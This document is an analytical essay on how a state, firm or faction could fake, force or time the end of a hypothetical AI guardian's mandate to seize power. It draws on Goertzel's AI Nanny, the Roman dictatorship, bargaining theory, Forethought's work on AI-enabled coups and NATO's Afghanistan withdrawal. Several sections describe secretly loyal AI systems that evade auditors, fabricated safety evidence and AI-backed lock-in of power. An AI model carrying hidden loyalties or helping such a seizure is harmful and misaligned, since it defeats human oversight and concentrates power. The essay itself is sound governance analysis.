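# Engineered termination triggers: how the end of an AI guardian's mandate could be manufactured to seize power

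## AI guardians and the conditions that end their authority

An AI guardian is a proposed AI, more capable than any human, that would hold limited governing authority for a temporary purpose and then step down. Its purpose is usually to keep the dangers of advanced technology, including AI, in check until people learn to control them, since the dangers may grow faster than that control. Its mandate is the set of rules for what it may do and when its authority ends. A termination trigger, or trigger, is a condition that ends the mandate when it is met, such as certified safety, a vote or a date. Nobody has built a guardian, and the existing designs are sketches.

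The end of an AI guardian's mandate favours whoever is strongest afterwards. A faction, state or firm that expects to be strongest therefore has a reason to bring that end about. An engineered trigger is a termination condition that someone causes, fakes or times to gain power from the guardian's exit.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) described a machine that would delay the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence, until people had worked out how to make it go well. Goertzel's argument has five premises. The first four are that halting technology is impractical, that its advance lets small groups do more damage with less money and skill, that people will become less and less able to monitor all this themselves, and that a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could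 safely become vastly superhuman. The fifth is a value judgement that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. The nanny's rule has to end because of this fifth premise, since the other four alone would support a permanent guardian.

Goertzel imagined a system about as far above humans as humans are above apes, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a great many robots. Its built-in goals would include:

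- a strong inhibition against changing those goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a duty to hand the world over, before 200 years have passed, to an AI more intelligent than itself
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful goods
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose, if they knew of them in advance
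- a mandate to stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it is misreading its goals

The 200-year clause sets a date for the handover and names another AI, rather than a human government, as the successor. The majority clause requires the nanny to predict what most people would oppose, without holding a vote. It restrains particular acts but gives people no way to dismiss the nanny. Read literally, it could even conflict with the 200-year clause. If most people in year 200 dreaded the handover, the nanny would be ordered to leave but inhibited from doing so. Goertzel does not discuss this case.

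Goertzel called the figure of 200 years "somewhat arbitrary". On what happens afterwards he wrote, "I have no effing idea, and that's the whole point", since two centuries of protected research should leave people better placed to answer. If the hard problems were still unsolved, people could launch the nanny again, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control. If someone solved them after 20 years, everyone would still have to wait out the other 180, and he recommended patience. These answers show that a fixed date is a poor guide to whether the problems have been solved, which is what people care about.

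Goertzel came closest to the subject of engineered triggers when he considered whether the AI nanny's builders might install a secret override. He replied that rivals who suspected one would probably capture the builders and torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk of an override. He was concerned with who controls the nanny while it rules and did not ask who might gain by getting rid of it.

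In a journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel allowed for a nanny that prevents the Singularity forever as well as one that only delays it. An entry on the idea at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists three possible durations: until a set time, until set conditions are met, or permanently. It also records an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel's fourth premise assumes that they are wrong. If they are right, the builders must finish most of the work that the nanny was supposed to provide time for.

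### Bounded authority, handoff and handback

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) specifies a narrower design from political theory, which it calls bounded superintelligent authority, without proposing that anyone build it. Five conditions define this authority. An AI system far more capable than any human institution fills a defined role in a layered structure of government. A constitution limits it to a stated domain, such as monitoring existential risks or checking compliance with treaties. National, regional and local bodies keep every power they have not expressly delegated. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role. The arrangement must be reauthorised periodically.

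If a guardian's authority lapses without regular reauthorisation, an opponent only has to block one renewal to end it, whereas under Goertzel's rule they have to wait for the end date or somehow force an earlier exit. Rost assigns renewal to the lower tiers of government but does not specify how often it must happen or what follows if they deadlock.

Rost then tested the design against six requirements from political theory and AI safety, and found structural failures on four of them. The most important finding for triggers concerns oversight. Legislators can judge a central bank because they can see whether inflation stayed on target and can follow the bank's explanations. They could not judge a radically more capable guardian this way, so a formal power to override it would be of little use to them because they could not tell when to use it. Whoever decides on renewal would face the same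 difficulty and would depend heavily on what other people told them about the guardian's record.

In 2026, writers on AI safety discussed a related subject, which they called handoff. *Handoff* (2026), a reference page on the internet forum LessWrong, defines it as a group of humans granting AIs a position of trust, decision-making power, or both, and lists reversibility as one of the ways handoffs differ. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when the AIs could take over if they chose to. They hand off decisions when the AIs make the choices in practice, as a grand vizier does for a child king whose word is still law. Kokotajlo argues that people might do either because the alternatives may look worse, for instance in an arms race close to war, or when two rival powers need a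 treaty enforced and neither trusts the other's people to keep it.

Some of these writers want humans to get the decisions back, and others are less concerned about it. In a June 2026 essay for Forethought, a research organisation, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued for handing off to philosophically reflective AIs because they are more likely to get important moral questions right. In *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026), Cleo Nardo expected something closer to a guardianship, in which the AIs would keep to "minimal goals": ending the period of acute danger, preventing illegitimate concentrations of power such as coups, and protecting human deliberation from manipulation. The AIs might then hand decisions back because they had concluded that the handoff was a mistake, had achieved the minimal goals, could not go further without becoming more capable than they could safely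 be, or had recognised that their own values had gone wrong. In each case the AIs make the judgement themselves, and none of the cases involves an outsider who wants them to leave.

Nardo thought handback likely enough that people should not dismantle human decision-making institutions in the meantime. A reader replied that this was too weak, because institutions can continue to exist while the people in them lose the skill to govern, and reviewing an AI's proposals does not maintain that skill. This loss matters under the definition of permanent disempowerment in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which requires both that people lose influence over their future and that they permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Temporary delegation does not qualify, and on this view a guardianship is tolerable only as long as people could still take control.

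### The Roman dictatorship

The oldest model of such an office is the Roman dictatorship. A consul, one of Rome's two chief magistrates, named a dictator for a stated task, most often a military crisis. The dictator served until the task was done, for at most six months. Cincinnatus resigned after 15 days in 458 BC. In *The Roman Dictatorship*, Bret Devereaux (2022) counted about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, none of which ended in a seizure of the state.

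*The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship* (Vervaet, 2018) explains that a Roman consul's office lapsed automatically at the end of the year, whereas a dictator stayed in office until he formally abdicated. Romans expected him to abdicate once his task was complete and treated staying on as an abuse. The rest of the state made him leave. On Devereaux's account, the other magistrates kept their posts, the dictator could not make laws alone, he had no power over the tribunes who protected the common people, and his soldiers were citizens who had served under him for a few months at most.

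Sulla removed these limits in 82 BC. His mandate was to write whatever laws he thought best and to reconstitute the Republic. It had no end date, and Vervaet stressed that only Sulla could judge when he had finished. He eventually resigned. Caesar used the same kind of office, had it renewed repeatedly, and became dictator for life in 44 BC. Machiavelli defended the original office in a chapter of the *Discourses* headed *That the authority of the dictator did good and not harm*, because it had a fixed term and was meant for a limited emergency. He blamed Rome's servitude on the lengthening of terms of power.

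Sulla became dictator by exploiting the gap between one government and the next. With one consul dead and the other in flight, the Senate chose an interrex, a caretaker who held office for five days and had authority only to hold elections. Sulla, with an army in Rome, made the interrex propose the law that created the new dictatorship. An AI guardian's handover period would be a similar gap, lasting from the declaration that a trigger has been met until successor institutions are securely established.

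Rome therefore supports the claim that a temporary office can work for three centuries when strong institutions surround it. It is a limited guide to AI guardians for two reasons. First, a dictator was one man, whom other Romans could watch, judge and punish, and Rost argued that radical superiority would undermine all of those checks at once. Second, the Romans were guarding against a dictator who would not leave, and a rival had little need to cut short a six-month term. The nearest case in Devereaux's account is from 217 BC, when the people gave the dictator Fabius Maximus's deputy powers equal to his own. Fabius had to rescue the deputy in battle, and abandoning Fabius's cautious strategy led to the disaster at Cannae a year later. The people's decision weakened a guardian and did harm, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone planned it to seize the state.

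### Three kinds of trigger

Three kinds of trigger can end a mandate. The first is an achieved state, a condition in the world that has been met, such as a Roman dictator winning his war or Nardo's AIs meeting their minimal goals. The second is a vote by enough people or governments, as in Rost's reauthorisation. The third is a date, as in Goertzel's 200-year limit. The Roman dictatorship combined an achieved state with a date.

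An invented mandate can hold all three. Suppose that forty states sign a treaty giving a guardian one job: to stop anyone from building an AI system more capable than the guardian until people know how to keep such systems under control. The guardian may inspect large computing centres and shut down forbidden projects. It has no say over taxes, courts or borders. Its authority ends on the first of these events:

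1. The safety clause: a board of nine scientists certifies that people have a reliable method for controlling AI systems more capable than the guardian.
2. The vote clause: two thirds of the voters in a referendum across all forty states choose to end the mandate.
3. The date clause: thirty years have passed since the treaty took effect.

The treaty then allows twelve months for the guardian's powers to pass to an inspectorate that the forty states run together.

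The certifier is the person, body or procedure that declares a trigger met. The board certifies the safety clause, and whoever counts the ballots would certify the vote clause. A trigger based on a date needs hardly any certifying. Because the guardian certifies nothing under this treaty, a faction could trigger the safety clause by deceiving the nine scientists on the board and would not have to deceive a superhuman system, which may be impossible.

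Someone could engineer each clause. A firm might feed the board false test results, a government might stage the referendum, and an alliance might prepare its forces for the first day of year thirty-one. A trigger can also be engineered when its condition is genuinely met. A laboratory might find the method, hide it for three years while building up its own position, and publish in the week that suits it best. The board's certificate would be accurate, but the laboratory would still have timed the guardian's exit to gain power.

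Engineered triggers are hard to identify from outside because they are defined partly by motive. Researchers who solve the control problem and publish at once also cause the safety clause to be met, but this is what everyone hoped for. In a referendum campaign, sincere opponents of the guardian may campaign alongside people who intend to replace it.

An engineered termination differs from two other failures. In the first, the guardian itself is the danger because it refuses to leave. The remedy researchers look for is corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown, but making a guardian easier to remove also makes it easier to remove for bad reasons. The second is an honest early exit, in which nobody is trying to profit. The board might be wrong, or the guardian might resign in good faith, as the dictator Manius Valerius did in 494 BC, when he had beaten the foreign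 enemy and the Senate refused the compromise he urged at home.

### False exit and overstay

Every trigger can fail in two ways. The guardian can leave before the trigger's purpose has been achieved (a false exit) or remain after it has been achieved (an overstay). Making a trigger harder to meet lowers the risk of a false exit but raises the risk of an overstay.

Let *p* be the probability, on the board's evidence, that the control method is reliable, *F* the harm of a false exit, and *O* the harm of one more year of overstay. The expected harm of certifying now is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected harm of waiting a year is *p* × *O*, so certifying is better when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *O*). If a false exit would be 99 times as bad as a year's overstay, the board should certify only when it is more than 99% sure that the method is reliable.

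Goertzel's date does not depend on *p*. If a solution arrives in year 20, the guardian overstays by 180 years, and if none has arrived by year 200, the result is a false exit, which people could repair only if they were still able to launch the nanny again. A guardian that stays too long can still leave later, but if Nardo's reader is right about skills wasting away, each extra year leaves the successors less fit to take over and makes the eventual exit more dangerous.

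The calculation also assumes that the evidence is genuine. Requiring 99% confidence protects a board well against its own mistakes, but much less against a firm that writes the test reports, because a firm that knows the standard can fabricate results that meet it.

### What evidence there is

Almost nobody has written directly about the conditions that would end an AI guardian's authority. Rost found no established literature on a bounded governing role for a superintelligence, and he left the dynamics of transition out of his paper. The forum page on handoff lists four posts, the earliest from January 2026.

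Evidence from human institutions has to substitute for direct evidence about AI guardians. Caputo (2025), for example, drew on administrative law in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, because government agencies also know more than the legislatures that create them and may drift from their original goals. The closest precedents for termination triggers are military withdrawals tied to conditions or dates, contracts that pay out when a milestone is met, plebiscites, and transitional governments that promised to dissolve themselves. These cases are good evidence of how people behave, such as what they will do to a certifier when a lot depends on the certificate, or how rivals act as a deadline approaches. They offer very little evidence of how a guardian would behave, because in none of them was the departing power more capable than everyone it left behind.

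## What a faction gains by ending the guardianship

While a guardian is in office, few people have reason to compete for supreme power. Under the invented treaty of forty states, a firm that secretly builds an AI more capable than the guardian can expect the guardian to find the project and shut it down. Once the guardian leaves, the same project could make its owner the strongest power in the world. Whoever has the chips, plans and staff ready on that day has a head start, and the party that arranged the exit is the most likely to be ready because it knew the date in advance.

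Any exit by the guardian, honest or engineered, reopens the contest for power. A faction that engineers the exit also chooses when it happens, so its gain from engineering is the power it would hold afterward minus the power it would hold after an honest exit.

### Why rivals cannot promise restraint

The rivals could avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing in advance how to share power after the guardian. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why states often fail to make such bargains, even when their leaders are rational. Leaders conceal or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, and they sometimes cannot trust each other to keep a deal that both would prefer to war. The second is called a commitment problem.

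Fearon illustrated it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they left each other alone than had a gunfight. They can live in peace if there is an effective sheriff. Otherwise neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot, and repeated dealings do not help, because a dead victim cannot retaliate. A guardian plays the sheriff's role, at least for the technologies that its mandate covers.

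The problem gets worse the more a side gains by moving first. Suppose two blocs dispute everything the guardian used to police. Either bloc has a 60% chance of winning if it moves first and a 40% chance if it moves second, and each would lose 5% of what is at stake by fighting. Each can then expect 55% of the stakes from attacking first, so it will leave the other alone only if its share is at least that large. Those two shares would add up to 110%. Under Fearon's condition, no peaceful division can hold without an enforcer when the advantage of moving first (here 20 percentage points) exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting (here 10).

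Fearon doubted that this extreme case explains many wars. He thought that the advantage of striking first mostly makes other disputes harder to settle. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had previously lived at peace with the same military technology. This reason for doubt is weaker for a guardian's exit, because the rivals would have no record of living at peace without the guardian while more powerful AI was within their reach.

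Commitment problems also arise when power shifts over time. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have wanted to promise moderation in the Balkans, but nothing would have held it to that promise once it was stronger. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same mechanism underlies wars of this kind, first-strike wars, and several models of coups and civil wars. A side that is strong now can secure a share of the benefits by force. To buy it off, the weaker side must promise later payments, but by then the weaker side will be strong enough to refuse them. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each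 side gets as much as it could take by force. If the states are very patient and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, Powell's formula predicts war when the weaker side's chance of winning is due to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

This mechanism could operate years before a guardian is due to leave. Suppose one state leads the world in AI when the forty-state treaty takes effect. The guardian forbids anything more capable than itself, so the leader soon reaches that limit and its rivals start to catch up. By year ten the leader can see that it would be the strongest power if the guardian left now, but only one of several if it left in year thirty. Its rivals could offer it a permanent majority on the inspectorate that is to succeed the guardian, but it could not be sure they would keep that promise once the guardian had gone and they had grown stronger. The leader therefore has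 a reason to force an early exit, even if it is neither greedy nor mistaken about anyone's intentions. A government might even fake a trigger only because it expected a rival to do so first.

The comparison with war between states is imperfect. Fearon and Powell assume that nobody can enforce an agreement, whereas a guardian could enforce one until it left. If its mandate allowed, it could also redistribute the sources of power before leaving. Fearon noted that a rising state may avoid attack by reliably giving up some of its new strength, and that European states sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. But a forged certificate takes few resources to produce, while a war destroys a great deal, so on Powell's reasoning a much smaller shift in power could make forgery worthwhile than would justify a war.

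*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. If a guardian left too early, the world would return to that period.

### An illustrative model

A motive is not enough to make an attempt worthwhile. The model below is illustrative and its numbers are invented, but it separates the things that a faction would have to weigh:

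- *q* is the chance that the attempt succeeds in removing the guardian.
- *s*ₑ is the faction's share of power after an engineered exit.
- *s*ₕ is its share after an honest exit.
- *V* is the total value at stake.
- *c* is the cost of making the attempt.
- *d* is the chance that someone detects a failed attempt.
- *L* is the penalty for a failed attempt that someone detects.

Engineering the exit pays when

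*q*(*s*ₑ − *s*ₕ)*V* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*dL*

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected cost. If *V* = 100, *s*ₑ = 0.5, *s*ₕ = 0.1, *q* = 0.2, *c* = 2, *d* = 0.5 and *L* = 10, the gain is 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8 and the cost is 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 6. The expected gain exceeds the expected cost even though the attempt will probably fail.

| Case | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
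| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting figures | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| *s*ₑ falls from 0.5 to 0.3 | 4 | 6 | No |
| *q* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 4 | 6.5 | No |

In the last row the cost rises because the faction is more likely to fail and be punished. If the other starting figures stay the same, the faction breaks even at a share of 0.4 or a success chance of about 16%.

The penalty applies only to failed attempts, since a faction that wins is unlikely to punish itself. This helps the defenders, because a failed attempt leaves the guardian in office to impose the penalty. Doubling *L* to 20 would raise the expected cost of an attempt to 10, which is more than the expected gain. But a single success is enough to remove the guardian. If ten factions faced the starting figures and each tried once, independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 89%.

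The gap between *s*ₑ and *s*ₕ is the hardest quantity to estimate. It depends on how a faction could turn a head start into control. Choosing the date gains a faction little if every exit leads to the same scramble for power, but a great deal if a few months of preparation decide the outcome.

### From an exit to control

One route is a coup. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three features of advanced AI that would make coups easier:

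- **Singular loyalty.** Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. A leader who replaces them with AI systems that obey only the leader escapes this check.
- **Secret loyalty.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Once one generation of systems has a hidden loyalty, its owner can order it to build the same loyalty into the next, until compromised systems reach the army.
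- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have much better AI than everyone else for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

These features reinforce one another. An executive whose AI workforce is openly loyal can use it to insert secret loyalties, and exclusive access makes those loyalties harder for outsiders to find. The Forethought report warns that auditors may miss hidden loyalties if their own AI is weaker than the developer's. A guardian with inspection powers would not have that handicap, but the human inspectorate that replaced it might. How much a faction gains from the guardian's exit depends on the mandate. The guardian in the invented treaty has no authority over domestic politics, so a general could overthrow one of the forty governments while the guardian was still in office.

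A handover period also suits a coup because a coup's success depends largely on who people expect to win. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cited Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. A tenth of an army can succeed if the rest would rather keep the old leader but do not know that their colleagues feel the same. Davidson thought the same could hold for military AI if 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. During a handover, many people and machines would be waiting for confirmation of who was in charge, and a faction that had chosen the date could have its announcement ready.

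Another route is to build a new superintelligence before anyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out the basic argument for the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across intellectual work. The builders must decide whom their AI will obey, and by default this would be the project's governing board. If the AI can then improve itself very quickly, the project gains a large advantage. Unless others act in time, the project might automate almost the whole economy, raise its own army, disarm other powers and block competing projects. It would then be a de facto world government, and other people would regain power only if the project chose to give it back.

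The argument depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how far one project can manage without outsiders. According to the central estimates cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months of the full automation of AI research if no other bottleneck emerged. At that pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's speed. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was already doing 26% of the company's research and development work on its own, with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. The acceleration is less certain, because shortages of computing power or data, long training runs and tasks that are hard to automate could slow it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes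 mixed.

When a guardianship ends, many states and firms might own AI systems just below the guardian's level, so a new project would face much stronger rivals than the first AGI project would. These states and firms might also have spent decades accumulating chips and untested ideas that the guardian had not let them use. The first large project after the guardianship could then advance further in one step than any project before it. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

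A faction could also take over what the guardian leaves behind. Goertzel's AI nanny would have worldwide surveillance and a great many robots, and anyone who inherited them intact could run a police state without having to build one. The guardian in the treaty has less to leave, but its inspectors can enter every large computing centre and shut down forbidden projects. A state that captured the new inspectorate during the twelve-month handover could close its rivals' projects and spare its own. The equipment might be more dangerous without the guardian, because a guardian can refuse an order that its mandate forbids, while simpler machines may obey whoever holds formal command. The Forethought report describes the same flaw in automated armies whose designers gave too much weight to one person's orders.

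### What factions, states and firms bring

States start with armies, police forces and legal authority. Davidson argued in the AXRP interview that a head of state could openly put loyal AI systems into the army, arguing that the army has always obeyed its commander-in-chief. There would then be no secret to discover. The main obstacle is that other states are watching and can respond. A powerful state would also tend to do well from an honest exit, so in the model it has a high *s*ₕ and less to gain by cheating. A state in relative decline, like the treaty's early leader, is an exception.

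Firms would have the best AI, and a company has exclusive access to its own strongest systems by default, whereas a president would have to intervene in their development to get the same access. But a company would have to hide any loyalty it built into its systems, which Davidson thought might be very difficult. Someone with a better test might examine a stored copy of the system five years later and expose the plot. A modern army would also use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and the company would have to keep secret control of enough of them despite the army's security checks. Forethought rates a private company as less likely to become a world government than a government project or a group of governments, because the government of the company's country has far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. For the narrower task of engineering a trigger, a firm has the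 advantage of producing much of the evidence a safety board would rely on.

A faction can also be a small group inside a larger body, such as officers in an army or engineers in a laboratory. It has little power of its own, so it has to misuse the larger body's power. Its members would risk prison or death if they failed, but they have fewer people to keep quiet. An honest end to the guardianship would leave them with almost nothing, so even a modest share of power afterwards would be a large gain. Davidson suggested that the best-placed group in an AI company would combine the people who shape a system's behaviour with the people who test it for hidden aims.

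The most likely plot may combine all these strengths. A firm could supply the false evidence that removes the guardian, and a president could supply the troops once the guardian is gone. The two would then face the gunslingers' problem with each other.

### When an attempt does not pay

A faction has less to gain from timing the guardian's exit when its rivals are as strong as it is. Suppose five equally strong blocs each expect a fifth of the power after an honest exit, and good timing would raise one bloc's share only to a quarter. With the other starting figures unchanged, that bloc's expected gain is 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1, against a loss of 6. Forethought suggests that countries without the leading AI could preserve a balance by threatening war, or by withholding components needed to make advanced chips, until the leader gave them access. But such threats are dangerous, and Chan and colleagues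 warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals into pre-emptive action. The two blocs whose demands added up to 110% were also evenly matched.

Wider access to advanced AI would also lower *s*ₑ, since a parliament, a court or a rival company could use similar systems to detect and resist a seizure. Chan and colleagues add that advances in fields where defence has the advantage could make the world more stable. But sharing is harder to justify under a guardianship, which exists because some technologies are too dangerous to spread. A system that helps a legislature foil a plot might also help a small group design a virus. The Forethought report proposes sharing general reasoning and strategic ability with the public where possible. Where this would be too risky, it proposes giving access at least to staff, auditors, the executive and the legislature, and keeping weapons development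 under government oversight.

Turning a lead in AI into dominance might also take time and effort. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson examined whether the leading country could become dominant through economic growth alone. If growth kept accelerating for long enough, that country could produce more than 99% of global output. Davidson concluded, in Forethought's newsletter, that it could outgrow the rest of the world only if it tried hard to. The slower and more visible this process is, the more time other countries have to respond.

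Risk aversion is a less dependable restraint. Daniel Filan, interviewing Davidson for AXRP, argued that the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life. Such a person, he said, would hesitate to stage a coup with a secretly loyal system that had a one-in-twenty chance of hiding aims of its own. Davidson replied that a company prepared to deploy the system anyway would already have accepted most of this risk. He granted that plotters would want to spread the system faster, and that a real fear of losing control might stop them.

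Ending a guardianship early adds another risk, because the plotters would have to live in the unprotected world too. Suppose an engineered exit carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves the faction with nothing. The faction's expected share then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and in the model it only breaks even. This risk deters only people who believe in the danger. The people most likely to want the guardian gone are those who consider it unnecessary, and they will put the chance of disaster much lower.

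According to the Forethought report, many of those who might seize power are likely to be opportunists, who act only if they find an easy opening. They might exploit a guardian's exit without engineering one. The factions that would plan years ahead to remove a guardian could therefore be far fewer than those ready to take advantage when it leaves.

### Why a seizure might be permanent

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) examines why governments have failed to last, as when Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. Foreign states invade them, leaders grow old and die, new technology favours new values, and insiders rebel.

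They argued that AGI could remove all these causes for a regime that already dominated the world. No foreign state would be strong enough to intervene. AI officials would not age, and the regime could keep copies of them in many places. Loyal AI soldiers would not join a rebellion, and surveillance would be cheap enough to stop anyone from building a rival power. If some AI systems' aims began to drift, the regime could consult a fresh copy of the original or take a majority vote among many copies. On this argument, the regime could pursue its aims for at least millions of years.

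Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that this is feasible but said little about how likely it is. They were more confident that a dominant regime could store its aims and defend itself than that AI systems would keep those aims. Their argument also assumes uncontested economic and military power, which a coup in one country would provide only if that country were far ahead of the rest. But the regime would not have to be permanent from the start. It could secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure the next few centuries.

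For a faction that cares about the distant future, permanence makes the prize much larger. If *V* is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected gain on the starting figures is 80. The penalty for a detected failure would then have to exceed 195, up from 15, to make the expected gain negative. Penalties cannot keep growing with the prize, because people can lose no more than everything they have.

The same technology might help rivals keep their promises. Forethought notes that groups who disagree could jointly design AI systems to embody a compromise and give those systems the military power to enforce it. This would solve the commitment problem, but the enforcing system would be a kind of guardian, and if its authority ended, the contest would begin again.

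Lock-in also requires AI that reliably does what its owners want. A firm that fakes compliance with the treaty's safety clause has no reliable way to control its AI, so it might soon lose power to its own systems. The laboratory that finds a real method and hides it for three years avoids this problem, and by the time the guardian left, it would have had three years of practice controlling powerful AI before anyone else could begin.

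## Faking the achievement of safety

Under the invented treaty's safety clause, a board of scientists has to certify that people have a reliable control method. The board cannot directly observe whether such a method exists, so it has to rely on evidence such as test results, incident records and expert opinion. A faction that wants the guardian gone can manipulate this evidence without developing a reliable method.

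Often the easiest signal to change is the amount of visible trouble. Suppose a dangerous group can choose when to strike. If it strikes while the guardian is in office, the guardian will stop it and stay on. If it behaves just as a harmless group would, the guardian may leave, and the group can strike afterwards. Game theorists call this pooling. An observer cannot tell dangerous and harmless actors apart by watching them, so ten quiet years would be no evidence that the danger had passed.

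### The NATO handover in Afghanistan

The most detailed evidence of this behaviour comes from NATO's military withdrawal from Afghanistan. Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2021), in *Security Transitions*, examined how NATO handed the war to the Afghan army and police. In the first phase, between 2011 and 2014, NATO transferred responsibility for security district by district, while its troops stayed on to advise and support the Afghan forces. In the second, usually some months after a district's transfer, the troops left. NATO eventually gave up nearly 800 of its roughly 825 bases.

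NATO had wanted the pace to depend on conditions rather than the calendar. A joint Afghan and NATO board assessed each area on the strength of the Afghan forces, the safety of daily life, the state of local government and NATO's ability to adjust its own forces. But the board's assessments are still secret, and the Afghan cabinet had the final say. President Hamid Karzai reportedly wanted an ethnically and regionally balanced first group, which brought in districts that nobody had recommended. NATO had also committed to finishing in five groups by the end of 2014, so in practice the trigger depended on both the conditions achieved and a date.

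Fetzer and colleagues used a declassified military log of more than 200,000 insurgent attacks from 2008 to 2014, with the time, place and type of each. They combined it with a quarterly NATO survey of about 370,000 Afghans between 2008 and 2016. The survey was a useful check on the log, because soldiers handing over a district might record attacks less carefully.

For the first phase, they compared the change in violence in districts that had been transferred with the change over the same months in districts still waiting. This isolates the effect of the transfer if violence would otherwise have followed the same trend in both sets of districts, and the trends were similar before the transfers. Afterwards, attacks that caused casualties fell by about 0.12 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much violence normally varies. Close-range attacks fell by 0.10 and roadside bombs by 0.075.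 These falls were modest, but they remained after checks for whether violence had merely moved to other districts. The share of people who said security had improved rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 32%. The share who said the Taliban controlled their area did not change.

The effect of the second phase was harder to measure because commanders chose which bases to close and may have closed them first where they expected calm. A simple comparison shows no change in violence after the troops left. Fetzer and colleagues therefore used an instrument, meaning something that affected when the troops left but had no other influence on violence. Their instrument was the travel distance from a district to the nearest of ten airports that could handle the heavy cargo aircraft carrying equipment out of the country. Because there were few such airports, NATO closed outlying bases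 first and moved their contents inwards, so the distance helps to predict when a district lost its last base.

In the estimate that uses only the part of the timing explained by this distance, violence rose by 0.4 to 0.7 of a standard deviation after the troops left. That more than cancelled the earlier fall and left violence at least 0.3 of a standard deviation higher than before the handover began. The share of people who said security had improved dropped by about 18 points. People saw Afghan soldiers more often but were less likely to say the soldiers brought security.

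The fall in violence is better established than the rise, which appears only in the estimates that use the instrument. Those estimates are imprecise. For attacks that caused casualties, the plausible increase ranges from almost zero to more than one standard deviation. They also depend on the assumption that distance from a cargo airport affected the change in violence after 2011 only through the departure of troops. Fetzer and colleagues accounted for some other possible influences, such as distance from ordinary airports and provincial borders, but nobody can test the assumption fully.

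### Lying low

Their explanation, set out in a small signalling model, is that the Taliban were "lying low". The Taliban in a district are either weak or strong compared with the Afghan forces, and only the Taliban know which. In the first period they attack or stay quiet while NATO watches. NATO then decides whether to keep its troops there, and in the second period the Taliban choose again. Strong Taliban gain from attacking in either period, but they value a second-period attack more. Attacking in the second period is not worthwhile if NATO has stayed.

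Let *σ* be the probability that the Taliban are weak and *k* the cost to NATO of staying, on a scale where an attack in the second period costs NATO 1. Both types of Taliban stay quiet, and NATO leaves, when

1 − *σ* < *k* < 1

After a quiet first period, NATO has learned nothing about the Taliban's strength, so it expects to lose 1 − *σ* by leaving and leaves if it would lose more by staying. After an attack, NATO knows that the Taliban are strong, and it stays as long as it would lose less than 1 by doing so. Strong Taliban can therefore attack in the first period and lose their chance in the second, or wait for the second, which they value more. With *σ* = 0.7 and *k* = 0.5, NATO leaves despite a 30% chance of an offensive.

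In this model, NATO knows that the calm is worthless as evidence and leaves because staying is expensive. The real officials seem to have trusted the calm more. In July 2013 the US Department of Defense reported that the Afghan forces had performed effectively and lost no major bases. It had few other ways to judge them, because intelligence on the Taliban's strength was thin, as many as a third of Afghan troops left each year, and the standards for rating Afghan units changed during the transition.

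Fetzer and colleagues considered other explanations. The Taliban might have found it harder to recruit once foreign soldiers stepped back, or the Afghan forces might have been better at keeping order. Either could explain the fall in violence but not the later rise. A stronger alternative is that Afghan and NATO forces worked especially well together during the first phase and lost this advantage when NATO left, which would explain both changes. But the transfer brought no measurable improvement in the Afghan army's conduct or its perceived ability to fight alone, and no measurable increase in NATO's air support, medical evacuations or bomb clearance. These results make the explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

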